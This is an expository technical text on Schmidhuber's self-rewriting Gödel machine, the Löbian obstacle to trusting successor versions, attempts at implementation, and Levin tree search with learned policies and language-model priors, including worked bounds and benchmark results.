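4. `state2theorem` adds an observation, such as "bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555". The machine doesn't have to derive this from the axioms, because it has just read those bits. Inputs from the environment enter the proofs in the same way.

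5. `check` looks at the last line of the proof. If that line is a target theorem, which asserts that switching is better than carrying on, `check` sets a bit called *switchbit* to 1 and hands control to the candidate program.

6. The candidate rewrites whatever it was designed to rewrite. This may be one subroutine or all of the software, including the searcher and the axioms.

The machine keeps running while it reasons about itself, which complicates steps 4 and 5. In Schmidhuber's example, a technique calls `state2theorem` at step 7,770,000, and the theorem gives a time 5,555 steps later because reading the bits and the clock takes that long. Some parts of memory change whenever the machine tries to read them, and `state2theorem` does not report those. Because the machine keeps running, a target theorem is also about a specific future step $t_1$. If `check` finds that $t_1$ is too close,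 it does nothing. Otherwise it waits until $t_1$ before it starts the candidate.

Many rewrites would be modest. The machine might give its proof searcher 20% of the time instead of 50%, or change the order in which it tests proof techniques. Schmidhuber also describes a machine with a life of 100 years that spends the first ten building faster hardware. If the best policy is to press one button forever, the machine might delete its proof searcher, since further searching would only waste time. It may even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the old one, which rules out a function that simply gives huge rewards for nothing.

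### The target theorem and global optimality

In simplified notation, a target theorem has the form

$$u(\text{switchbit} = 1 \text{ at } t_1) \;>\; u(\text{switchbit} = 0 \text{ at } t_1).$$

The left side is the expected utility of starting the candidate program at step $t_1$. The right side is the expected utility of leaving the software as it is.

If the machine leaves its software as it is, it continues searching, so the right side includes the rewards from every later rewrite that the unmodified searcher would find and execute. The machine therefore won't accept a small improvement if continuing to search for a much better one has a higher expected reward.

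This observation is nearly the whole proof of Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it applies to any utility function they can express. Under these conditions, whenever the machine executes a rewrite, starting that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. If waiting were at least as good, the target theorem would be false, and the searcher couldn't have proved it.

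The last step of the argument works if the axioms are true, at least in what they imply about utility. Consistency alone is not enough. An axiom that a lever gives 3 units of reward is consistent even if the real lever gives none, and with that axiom the machine could prove a false target theorem.

Schmidhuber calls a switch to a new program "globally optimal" if switching now has a higher utility than letting the current searcher continue, even if a better program exists. Suppose program $A$ has a utility of 100 if the machine starts it now. Program $B$ would have a utility of 120 if it were available now, but the searcher would take so long to find it that waiting has a utility of only 90. The machine should switch to $A$, and this switch is globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense. If $A$ deletes the proof searcher, the machine will never find $B$.

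Waiting for a better rewrite is worth less when the proof searcher is slower, so the same mediocre rewrite may be "globally optimal" for one machine and not for another. The theorem covers only rewrites that the machine executes, so it also holds for a Gödel machine that never finds a target theorem and therefore never rewrites itself.

The target theorem also accounts for later rewrites by the new program. If the new searcher would accept harmful changes, those changes lower the left side of the inequality. Other designs for learning to learn have one level that improves the solver, another that improves the first level, and so on. In the Gödel machine, a single inequality covers all the levels, so Schmidhuber says they collapse into one.

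He also gives a relaxed version of the target theorem with $\ge$ in place of $>$, under which the machine rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite won't make things worse. In his example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8.00 pm and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to prove which route is best, but it can prove that it should set out now, so it makes that limited change and leaves the route for later.

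### The initial proof search

Schmidhuber's initial searcher, Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), is universal search applied to proof techniques, with a general prior $P$ in place of $2^{-l}$. In phase $i$, it runs each technique $w$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps, then erases what $w$ wrote in the scratch area.

The bound for universal search carries over. If some technique $w$ finds a proof in $f$ steps, the search takes fewer than

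$$\frac{4f}{P(w)}$$

steps, or up to twice that with the erasing. Schmidhuber states the result asymptotically. If a technique needs $f(k)$ steps for proofs of difficulty $k$, BIOPS needs $O(f(k))$, because $1/P(w)$ doesn't depend on $k$.

Suppose a language has 20 equally likely instructions, and a technique of eight instructions finds its proof in 10,000 steps. Then $1/P(w) = 20^8$, or about 26 billion, and the bound is about $10^{15}$ steps. A computer that performs a billion steps a second needs up to 12 days, or up to 24 days with the erasing. Each further instruction in the technique multiplies these times by 20.

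The advantage over Hutter's enumeration of proofs is that a short technique can print a long proof. A proof that a property holds for each of 5,000 memory cells may repeat the same argument 5,000 times. A search through all proofs in order of length would never reach it in practice, but a loop of a few instructions can print it.

The same technique may produce different proofs at different times because the inputs and memory it reads change. The bound therefore assumes that $w$ works whenever the searcher starts it. If a rewrite leaves the searcher intact, the machine can use OOPS to build on techniques that have already succeeded.

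BIOPS is only a starting point, and its constant $1/P(w)$ can be as large as any in universal search. The machine searches with this slowdown until it finds its first rewrite, when it can replace BIOPS with something faster.

### When a faster searcher is worth its cost

Schmidhuber's example of an easy target theorem is about a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. He argues that it may be easy to prove such a rewrite worthwhile without calculating the utility of making it or of not making it.

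Suppose the machine has a million seconds left to run and its solver earns 1 unit of reward per second. If nothing changes, the searcher will find a better solver after another 200,000 seconds, and the machine will then earn 3 units per second. A candidate program would make the searcher twice as fast. Installing it takes 10 seconds, during which the machine earns nothing.

| | Leave the searcher as it is | Double its speed |
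|---|---|---|
| Installation | – | 10 seconds at 0 |
| Until the better solver | 200,000 seconds at 1 | 100,000 seconds at 1 |
| With the better solver | 800,000 seconds at 3 | 899,990 seconds at 3 |
| Total reward | 2,600,000 | 2,799,970 |

The rewrite gains 199,970 units. More generally, if the old searcher needs $S$ more seconds to find the better solver, doubling its speed gains $S - 30$ units. The machine only has to prove that $S$ is more than 30 and that the old searcher would find the better solver before the machine's life ends, so it doesn't need the exact value of $S$.

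With only 50,000 seconds left, even the fast searcher would be too slow. The rewrite would lose 10 units and gain nothing, so the target theorem would be false. An asymptotic analysis can't distinguish the two cases, because it ignores a factor of 2 in both.

The difficult part is proving that the search will find something useful, since a faster searcher that finds nothing is no help. In this example, the machine has to prove that an improvement exists before finding it. It could instead use probabilities. If the axioms implied a 1% chance of finding the better solver in the time available, the expected gain would be about 1% of 200,000 units, or 2,000, which is still far more than the machine would give up. But someone would have to justify the axioms that imply this 1% chance.

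### Objections and replies

Gödel showed that any consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so there may be useful rewrites that the machine can never prove useful and therefore never makes. One can even construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any target theorem. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either if no proof exists.

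People often adopt improvements without a proof. An engineer who installs a new sorting routine usually runs it on a few thousand files and keeps it if it is faster. A Gödel machine can use the results of such a trial, since it can turn observations into theorems, but it also needs axioms that connect those results to an expected gain. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm worked more like the engineer. It kept a change to the learner only as long as measurements showed rewards coming in faster than before. He considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the older method doesn't necessarily favour changes that are provably the best.

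A second objection concerns the time needed to find the first proof. Until then, the machine performs like its initial solver with less computing time, because the proof search uses some of it. Michael Zhang, a PhD student in Toronto, argues in his notes that assuming a searcher able to find these proofs "almost feels like cheating". He reasons that if a Gödel machine would amount to general intelligence, building one must be at least as hard as building general intelligence. The difficulty must then lie in the proof searcher, he argues, since the solver is just a starting point.

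Schmidhuber answered doubts about automated proof by arguing that computers had already played a large part in important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map. In that case, however, mathematicians first reduced the theorem to a finite list of cases, which the computer then checked. Automated provers have improved a great deal since, but target theorems are an unusual test for them because these theorems concern a running program that has limited time and contains the prover itself.

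Some target theorems do have short proofs. Suppose the initial solver is AIXI-tl, which gets no reward during its long set-up phase. If the environment gives the maximum reward for pressing a lever, and the axioms include this fact, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever. Schmidhuber suggests adding generally useful theorems to the axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them. Nobody knows how many it would need in a realistic case.

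The third objection is that nobody can write down axioms for the real world. Schmidhuber replies that the axioms can describe uncertainty. They might state only that the inputs come from some computable probability distribution, or that the environment follows the Speed Prior and is therefore probably quick to compute. He argues that scientific papers already state their assumptions in this form, and that scientists often prove things about learning methods in uncertain environments. The axioms can also allow for faulty hardware, in which case the machine proves only that a rewrite is probably good.

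This shows that one can write the axioms, but it is still hard to choose how broad to make them. Axioms that allow every computable environment are probably true, but the machine can prove very little from them about whether a particular rewrite will help. Narrower axioms make proofs easier but are more likely to be wrong. A robot whose axioms state that the floor is dry may prove that it should move faster, and then slip on a wet floor. Its proof follows correctly from the axioms, and the machine has no safeguard besides requiring a proof.

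### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described another objection, from logic, in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares applied it to Gödel machines in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). All four worked on the question at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.

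Suppose a machine reasons in a formal theory $T$ and wants to replace itself with a slightly better version that also uses $T$. It can't predict every rewrite the new version will make, so it has to argue in general terms:

1. The new version takes its default action unless it has a proof in $T$ that another action is at least as good.
2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
3. So the new version always does at least as well as its default.

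People who trust $T$ will accept this argument. But the machine has to carry it out inside $T$, and step 2 then requires a proof in $T$ that $T$'s own theorems are true.

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that this fails. His theorem states that a theory $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only if $T$ already proves $\varphi$.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$". If we add to $T$ the assumption that $\varphi$ is false, the enlarged theory can deduce that $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$. This is equivalent to saying that adding "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. Since assuming that $\varphi$ is false leads to a contradiction, $T$ proves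 $\varphi$.

In step 2, $\varphi$ is "this action is at least as good as the default". If $T$ could prove, for every such statement, that the statement is true if $T$ proves it, then $T$ would prove all of them. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine would then have a proof that its default is the worst of all possible policies.

Fallenstein and Soares add an example, which they call the procrastination paradox, in which self-trust goes wrong without any formal logic. An agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It can press the button now or do nothing, in which case it will face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it does nothing, its later self will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. The agent reasons like this at every step and never presses the button.

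An agent that uses standard set theory does press the button, because it can't prove that waiting is safe. The Löbian obstacle is therefore useful here, and any way around it has to avoid bringing the paradox back. A proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced proofs with probabilities but had almost the same problem.

### Whether the obstacle stops a Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares describe a Gödel machine as an agent whose default is to remain a Gödel machine, and they conclude that it meets the obstacle twice. To switch to a successor that uses the same theory, it must show that the successor's proofs are reliable, which its theory can't do. It must also show that switching is better than staying as it is. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so a machine using one might accept any rewrite, including, by luck, the best possible one. Since the machine can't prove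 its own theory consistent, it can't rule out that staying as it is would have this result.

The Global Optimality Theorem still holds, because it only concerns rewrites for which the machine has already proved a target theorem. But the obstacle casts doubt on how many such proofs exist. Schmidhuber's assurance that later self-changes are "fully taken care of" depends on the requirement that the first change be provably good for all later ones. This requirement is demanding, and stating it doesn't show that the machine can meet it.

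Some rewrites avoid the difficulty. In the lever example, the new program contains no proof searcher, so the machine doesn't have to rely on the proofs of one. The reward for pressing is also the maximum, so the old program couldn't earn more per step even by luck. The machine only has to prove that the old program would go unrewarded for longer than the switch takes.

Doubling the speed of the searcher is a harder case, although Schmidhuber presents it as potentially easy. A faster searcher helps if the rewrites it finds are good, but it will also reach harmful rewrites sooner if the theory is unsound. The machine therefore has to rely on the quality of rewrites it hasn't seen, which Löb's theorem makes difficult. The calculation with 200,000 seconds avoided this problem by assuming that the next rewrite would triple the reward.

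A finite lifetime helps in principle, because the machine can then only check proofs of limited length. Gödel's result doesn't prevent a theory from proving that it contains no contradiction of length up to $n$. If the machine's environment is computable, a false target theorem would contradict a step-by-step simulation of the machine's life. So for a large enough $n$, the limited statement would be enough to justify trusting any target theorem the machine proves. But $n$ has to be large enough to cover that simulation, and the proof of the limited statement gets longer as $n$ grows, so the machine might well run out of time before finishing it.

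Another approach is to let each successor use a weaker theory. The first theory, $T_0$, is standard set theory, and each $T_{n+1}$ adds to $T_n$ the axiom that the theorems of $T_n$ are true. A machine using $T_7$ can trust a successor using $T_6$, which can trust one using $T_5$. After seven rewrites the machine reaches $T_0$ and can't justify another in this way. Fallenstein and Soares don't find this satisfactory.

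They consider a 2013 result by Fallenstein more promising. It gives an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each can prove that the next one's theorems are true, but only for theorems stating that some computer-checkable property holds at every time step. An example is the statement that, for every $\ell$, the machine doesn't destroy the world up to step $\ell$. If rewards are computable and count for less the later they come, the agent can put its target theorem into this form and justify rewrites indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares worked this out for their own simplified agent and report difficulty adapting their methods to the Gödel machine.

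Researchers say an agent tiles when it produces successors that keep its essential properties, as in LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask more generally how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They also sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility tile.

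This doesn't remove the obstacle for the Gödel machine as it stands. Its utility function contains probabilities, but it still accepts a rewrite only after a formal proof about those probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares's agent allows for uncertainty about its environment in the same way, and it also meets the obstacle.

### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, made the most sustained attempt to implement the Gödel machine. He and Schmidhuber presented the work in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011) at a conference on artificial general intelligence. A second paper, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, followed.

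In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview by Luke Muehlhauser, Steunebrink divides the Gödel machine into a Solver, a Searcher and a Scheduler that shares the time between them. The Searcher can inspect and change all three. Steunebrink had built a programming system, Sleight, on which they could run. It translates programs written in the language Scheme and runs them on a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose internal state the programs can read and alter. A program can break itself by altering that state, but it can't crash the virtual machine.

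Earlier systems of this kind used a tower of interpreters, each of which runs the one below it. A program changes how its own instructions work by modifying the interpreter above it. In theory the tower has no top, and Steunebrink objected that this leaves the meaning of a program without a definite basis. Sleight has a single interpreter and a stack of saved states, a design Steunebrink calls a "reflective bungalow".

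He also wanted the machine to choose when to inspect its own state. Sleight therefore divides all work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, which gives about 50 million possible interruptions a second on an ordinary desktop computer of the time. By default, a process pauses while another inspects it, but it can also keep running, so a program that inspects itself can observe the changes that the inspection causes.

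Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved. He was still working on the hardware axioms, which require describing the system's rules of operation inside a program that the system runs. He didn't yet know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they generally assume that the thing they reason about doesn't change. He also named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. By 2013 he had a platform for self-rewriting code, but not a machine that found a target theorem and acted on it.

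Steunebrink doubted that one could program a Gödel machine, switch it on and wait for results. He thought people might have to raise such systems more like children, with frequent tests and corrections. He was also working on AERA, a system designed to grow from a small initial program under supervision.

According to a copy of the encyclopedia article *Gödel machine* from August 2025, nobody has built a full implementation. Some recent coding agents use the name, but they test their rewrites instead of proving them useful.

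## Universal search guided by a learned model

Universal search is slow because its prior gives every program of length $l$ the same weight, $2^{-l}$, whatever the problem. OOPS improves on this by freezing successful programs for reuse, but Schmidhuber still set several of the starting probabilities by hand. A neural network can instead learn such probabilities from thousands of solved problems. Most of the theory still applies, because universal search has the same kind of bound for any prior.

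### Levin tree search

*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to puzzles and planning problems, where a solution is a sequence of actions. The possible sequences form a tree. The root is the starting position, and each node has a branch for every action available there. Expanding a node means generating the positions reachable from it in one action.

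A policy gives the probability of each action at each node. The probability $\pi(n)$ of a node is the product of the probabilities of the actions that lead to it. If these are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, then $\pi(n) = 0.2$.

Always expanding the most probable node can fail even on an easy problem. Suppose the first action leads either into a corridor or into a room, each with probability 1/2. The corridor is endless and has no branches, so every node in it has probability 1/2. Nodes further inside the room have probability at most 1/4, so the search follows the corridor forever, even if the solution is two steps away in the room.

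Levin tree search also takes the depth $d(n)$ into account, which is the number of actions from the root. It always expands the node with the lowest cost

$$\frac{d(n)}{\pi(n)}.$$

The ratio $d/\pi$ of depth to probability is $5/0.5 = 10$ for the fifth node of the corridor but only $2/0.25 = 8$ for a node two steps into the room with probability 1/4, so the search soon moves to the room. The logarithm of this ratio, $\log_2 (1/\pi) + \log_2 d$, has the same form as Levin complexity, with $\log_2 (1/\pi)$ in place of program length and depth in place of running time.

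The cost also limits the length of the search. Let $n$ be a solution with cost $c = d(n)/\pi(n)$.

1. Along any branch the depth rises and the probability never does, so the cost always increases. When the search reaches $n$, the nodes it has selected therefore form a tree in which every node costs at most $c$.

2. Consider the leaves of this tree. Each leaf $m$ has $d(m)/\pi(m) \le c$, so $d(m) \le c \cdot \pi(m)$.

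3. Every node except the root lies on the path to some leaf, and the path to $m$ contains $d(m)$ such nodes. The tree therefore has at most $\sum_m d(m) \le c \sum_m \pi(m)$ nodes besides the root.

4. No leaf lies on the path to another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, as in the Kraft inequality. The sum is therefore at most $c$.

So the search finds a solution within $d(n)/\pi(n)$ expansions, not counting the root. If there are several solutions, the bound holds for the cheapest.

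For a solution 20 actions deep, with four possible actions at each step, the bound depends on the policy as follows:

| Probability of each correct action | Probability of the solution | Maximum number of expansions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (uniform choice) | $9 \cdot 10^{-13}$ | about $2 \cdot 10^{13}$ |
| 0.5 | $10^{-6}$ | about $2 \cdot 10^7$ |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | about 165 |

At a million expansions per second, the search may take more than eight months with the uniform policy and 21 seconds with the second policy. With the third, it finishes almost immediately.

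In *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, Orseau and Lelis (2021) prove that for every policy and every search algorithm, some problems take nearly $d/\pi$ expansions, so no other search method can guarantee a much better bound using the policy alone.

### Tree search or repeated sampling

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 computer-generated levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The policy was a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. The team compared tree search with sampling, which chooses up to 200 moves at random according to the policy's probabilities and starts again if they don't solve the level. They also ran LAMA, a general planning program that needs no training.

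| Method | Levels solved | Total expansions |
|---|---|---|
| Levin tree search, uniform policy | 88 | 94.4 million |
| One sampled sequence per level | 669 | 0.09 million |
| Up to 200 sampled sequences per level | 881 | 5.8 million |
| Levin tree search, learned policy | 1,000 | 6.6 million |
| LAMA | 1,000 | 3.2 million |

The learned policy clearly helped, since the uniform policy solved only 88 levels with up to 100,000 expansions on each. The comparison with LAMA is less clear. Levin tree search used more than half of its expansions on two levels, and on the other 998 it needed 2.7 million, compared with LAMA's 3.1 million. It also found shorter solutions, averaging 40 moves to LAMA's 52. But training the network took 3.5 billion steps, over 500 times as many as the search.

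Sampling does better than Levin tree search when a problem has many solutions. Consider a tree with two actions at each node, a uniform policy, and a problem that half of all sequences of 30 actions solve. Sampling needs two attempts on average, or about 60 steps. Levin tree search first has to expand about a billion nodes, because it ranks all shallower nodes ahead of any solution.

However, sampling needs a limit on the length of each attempt, and it never succeeds if every solution is longer than the limit. Orseau and colleagues therefore also tried a schedule of limits, 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8 and so on, which eventually allows any length. The schedule increases the expected time by roughly a logarithmic factor, and in Sokoban it did no better than a fixed limit of 200 moves.

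Tree search has another advantage if the policy depends only on the current position. When two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the search can ignore the later one if it is no more probable than the first. But the search has to store every node it generates, while sampling stores only the current sequence.

### Learning from solved problems

The Sokoban network learned from a reward for each move, not from the search. Orseau and Lelis instead trained the policy on the search's own solutions, using a procedure from 2011 called Bootstrap:

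1. Start with a uniform policy and a small budget, such as 2,000 expansions per problem.

2. Try all the training problems, of which there were 50,000 for Sokoban. After every 32 attempts, adjust the policy to make the solutions found so far more probable.

3. If a full pass solves no new problem, double the budget. Then return to step 2.

The search solves the easiest problems first, and the policy learned from them lets it solve harder ones within the budget. This resembles Solomonoff's training sequence, except that nobody has to put the problems in order. The collection must still include a few problems that a uniform policy can solve, because learning can't start without them.

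Training aims to reduce the total search time, which is at most the sum of $d/\pi$ over all the solutions. Machine learning usually aims to maximise the product of the probabilities instead. Suppose two problems each have a solution 20 moves long. One policy gives each solution a probability of 1/100, and another gives them 1/10 and 1/1000. The products are equal, but the bounds on total search time are 4,000 and 20,200 expansions. Training on search time therefore puts more emphasis on problems where the policy is still poor.

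### Adding an estimate of the remaining distance

The policy's probabilities describe the path so far but not the distance left to the goal. Many planning programs use a heuristic $h(n)$ to estimate the number of moves left. The best known of these programs, A*, expands the node with the smallest $d(n) + h(n)$.

Orseau and Lelis combine the two in Policy-guided Heuristic Search. One version ranks nodes by $(d + h)/\pi$. If $h$ never overestimates the distance, its bound is at least as good as that of Levin tree search. A more aggressive version, PHS*, also estimates how improbable the rest of the path will be. It assumes that the policy will remain as accurate as it has been so far, which gives the cost

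$$\frac{d + h}{\pi^{\,1 + h/d}}.$$

Levin tree search gives the same score to two nodes at depth 10 that each have probability $2^{-10}$, even if one is an estimated two moves from the goal and the other ten. PHS* scores them at about 49,000 and 21 million, and since it expands nodes with lower scores first, it expands the nearer one much sooner. With a poor heuristic, however, the bound for PHS* can be worse than Levin tree search's bound of $d/\pi$.

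On the Sokoban test set, PHS* needed 1,522 expansions per level, compared with 2,640 for Levin tree search. On the 24-tile puzzle, which involves sliding numbered tiles around a 5×5 grid, PHS* solved all 1,000 test puzzles, while Levin tree search solved only nine. But weighted A*, a variant of A* that puts more weight on the heuristic, also solved all 1,000, using fewer expansions than PHS* and no policy. The learned heuristic was evidently much more useful than the learned policy in this puzzle.

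### A policy that is easier to train

The neural network, rather than the search, might have caused the failure on sliding tiles. Training may not find a network's best parameters, because the loss, the quantity that training reduces, can have many local minima. In *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023) replaced the network with a simpler model whose loss is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one.

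The model consists of many small patterns, or contexts, such as "there is a wall to the left". Each context has its own table of probabilities for the possible actions. To choose an action, the model multiplies the probabilities from all the contexts that apply and rescales the results to add up to 1. A context can therefore rule out an action by giving it a probability near zero. If three contexts each rule out a different one of four actions and give the other three equal probabilities, no context gives any action more than 1/3, but the rescaled product gives the remaining action a probability close to 1.

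The loss is convex in the parameters. For each action on the path, $1/\pi$ contains a factor that is a sum of terms of the form $e^{\text{linear function of the parameters}}$. Multiplying these sums gives another sum of the same form, and every such sum is convex.

The results below are for the same kinds of test problem, with learned policies and heuristics throughout. PUCT is the search method used in the Go program AlphaGo. Expansion counts are averages over the problems each method solved.

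| Method | Sokoban solved | Expansions | 24-tile solved | Expansions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUCT | 22.9% | 10,021 | 0% | – |
| A* | 99.5% | 8,697 | 0.3% | 34,146 |
| Weighted A* | 100% | 3,729 | 100% | 1,990 |
| Levin tree search, neural network | 100% | 2,640 | 0.9% | 39,006 |
| PHS* | 100% | 1,522 | 100% | 2,867 |
| Levin tree search, context models | 100% | 2,132 | 100% | 5,667 |

The same search now solved every sliding-tile puzzle, so the neural policy had been the weak point. Context models still needed more expansions than PHS* or weighted A*, but each expansion was much faster, so they took about a quarter of a second per puzzle, compared with 2.8 seconds for PHS* and 1.6 for weighted A*. In Sokoban they took 0.12 seconds per level, compared with 19.5 for Levin tree search with the network. The $d/\pi$ bound doesn't reflect this difference because it counts expansions, not time.

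For Rubik's cube, each context contained the colours and positions of just two of the small cubes. Orseau and colleagues trained the model on cubes scrambled with more and more turns, then tested it on 1,000 cubes scrambled 100 times each. It solved all of them with an average of 498 expansions. DeepCubeA, a 2019 system with a large neural network, needs about 600,000. But DeepCubeA is designed to find solutions of nearly minimal length, and its solutions average 21.5 turns, while those of the context models averaged 82. For an 82-turn solution, the bound is about 510 expansions if the policy assigns each correct turn a probability of 97.8%.

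Convexity guarantees the best parameters only for a given set of solutions. The search policy affects which solutions are found, and a different policy might have found others that are easier to learn from. Orseau and colleagues also give a guarantee for problems that arrive one at a time, but they note that it may not strictly apply to the Bootstrap procedure. They leave open whether a learner can compete with the best policy for the same problems, rather than only the best policy for the same solutions.

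### Restarting from promising positions

Even with a good policy, long solutions are hard to find, because the probabilities of all their steps multiply. People often avoid this problem by recognising when they have made progress and continuing from there. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) gives the example of a binary tree of depth 100 with a single solution at the bottom. At depth 50, 1,000 nodes are marked, and the solution lies below one of them. The search can detect that a node is marked only when it reaches that node.

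With a uniform policy, Levin tree search can't use the marks and may visit $2^{99}$ nodes, or about $6 \cdot 10^{29}$. Finding all the marked nodes first and then searching below each one takes at most about $1001 \cdot 2^{51}$ visits, or $2 \cdot 10^{18}$, even though 999 of the marks are misleading.

Their algorithm, √LTS (pronounced "root-LTS"), does this without separate stages. In effect, it starts a new Levin tree search at every node it visits and divides its time among these searches. A function called the rerooter gives each node a weight $w$, which determines its share. For any way of dividing the path to the solution into stages, the number of visits is at most

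$$1 + \max_i \frac{w_{\text{total}}}{w_i}\, c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of stage $i$ for a search that starts at its first node, $w_i$ is the weight of that node and $w_{\text{total}}$ is the weight of all the nodes visited so far. Only the hardest stage counts. In the example, the root and the marked nodes have equal weights and all others have none, so $w_{\text{total}}/w_i$ is at most 1001 and each stage costs about $2^{51}$.

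If Levin tree search takes time $T$, √LTS with $q$ restarting points takes on the order of $q \cdot T^{1/q}$ time in the best case. For $T = 10^{12}$ and $q = 4$, this is about 4,000 steps, ignoring a constant. Solomonoff's training sequences replaced one large conceptual jump with several small ones, and good restarting points do the same within a single problem.

Misleading marks unavoidably lengthen the search. Orseau and colleagues prove that if there are $q$ marked nodes and the solution can lie up to $a$ steps below any of them, every algorithm needs at least $(q+1)\,2^{a-1}$ visits on average. This holds even for an algorithm that starts with a list of all the marked nodes.

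The 2024 paper leaves open how to choose the weights. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) proposes two methods and a combination of both. One method groups the positions found so far into densely connected clusters, such as the rooms of a building, and gives each new node a weight of 1 divided by the approximate size of its cluster. The weight is high when the search enters a new room and falls as the search explores that room further.

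The other method uses a learned heuristic and sets the weight to $e^{-\alpha h(n)/h(\text{root})}$. With $\alpha = 10$, a node half as far from the goal as the start gets about 150 times the weight of one as far away as the start. Tuero and colleagues report that their methods learn from substantially less search than versions without restarts, and that they work in complex environments where systems that generate explicit subgoals fail.

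### Language models as priors over programs

A language model is also a policy that gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probability $P$ of a complete program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The simplest way to solve a problem with the model is to sample programs and test each one. If each sample is correct with probability $P$, this takes $1/P$ samples on average.

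A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 needs between seven and eight samples, on average, to produce a 200-token program. At 0.95, it needs about 28,500. Choosing tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about $10^{940}$ samples. For universal search, this means the program is over 3,000 bits long in a code that treats all tokens alike, but about 15 bits long in a code based on the model that averages 0.95.

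If several programs are correct, $P$ is their total probability. If a thousand correct programs were each as likely as the one above, finding one would take 29 samples on average. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, uses language models to propose programs and tests them automatically.

Achille and Soatto extend Levin's theorem to language models, including those that reason in text instead of writing code. Given any distribution $m$ over programs, they construct a solver that is at most a factor of $C/m(A)$ slower than any solver $A$, where $C$ is the overhead of simulating $A$. Levin's factor $2^{l}$ is the special case where $m$ depends only on program length.

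The running time of a language model varies from one sample to the next, so a measure of it has to account for lucky guesses. Suppose the task is to find a 30-bit password by brute force. A program could guess the first 20 bits at random and try all $2^{10}$ possibilities for the rest. Each run is short, but only one in $2^{20}$ succeeds, so guessing saves no time overall. Achille and Soatto therefore divide the length of a successful run by its probability, which gives $2^{10} \cdot 2^{20} = 2^{30}$ steps however many bits the program guesses. They call this ratio, which Levin tree search also uses, proper time, and show that a systematic search visits at most about twice that many nodes.

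Sampling can take far longer if each run continues until it finishes. Suppose a model enters a line of reasoning of length $2^n$ with probability $\varepsilon \cdot 2^{-n}$, for every $n$. Each of these infinitely many possibilities adds $\varepsilon$ to the average running time, so the average is infinite even though every run ends. Achille and Soatto conclude that a language model is not an optimal solver by itself and needs a search procedure around it. That procedure can keep several lines of reasoning open, as Levin tree search does, or restart runs on a suitable schedule.

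A model could avoid these problems by sampling each run with probability proportional to its original probability divided by its length. Running every sample to the end would then, on average, take no longer than the proper time. But computing these probabilities takes far too long, so a model would have to learn to predict both whether an attempt will succeed and how long it will take.

### How much past data can help

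Achille and Soatto also ask how much faster a solver can become by learning from data $D$. Let $\ell(h)$ be the code length of a solution $h$, meaning $-\log_2$ of its probability under the model, and $\ell(h \mid D)$ its code length after training. Then

$$\log_2(\text{speed-up}) = \ell(h) - \ell(h \mid D).$$

Each bit that training cuts from the code halves the search time. Shortening the code from 40 bits to 25 makes the search $2^{15}$, or about 33,000, times faster. Information in a prompt has the same effect. A hint that shortens the code by ten bits makes the search about a thousand times faster, reducing 17 hours to a minute.

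The equation follows from the definition of proper time, as Achille and Soatto acknowledge, because the length of the solution cancels out. It is harder to determine how many bits a given set of data can save. If past and future solutions are independent samples from the same process $q$, the data can help only by providing information about $q$, so the saving is at most about $K(q)$ bits, the length of the shortest program for $q$. If the solutions are sampled from the universal prior, there is almost nothing to learn, because a very short program defines that prior.

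Achille and Soatto infer that learning helps most when the world is complex, and they call the opposite intuition severely misleading. Schmidhuber had suggested that experience is useful because a short program may run the real world. The two views can be reconciled, because even for a very simple process with a 1,000-bit description, the limit allows a speed-up of $2^{1000}$, far more than any practical search needs.

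For human text, they assume a version of Hilberg's law, under which the information that one passage shares with another keeps growing with length, as a power $\beta$ between 0 and 1. They derive that training on $n$ tokens gives a solution of $T$ tokens a speed-up of

$$\log_2(\text{speed-up}) \approx T^{\beta} - \beta\, \frac{T}{n^{1-\beta}}.$$

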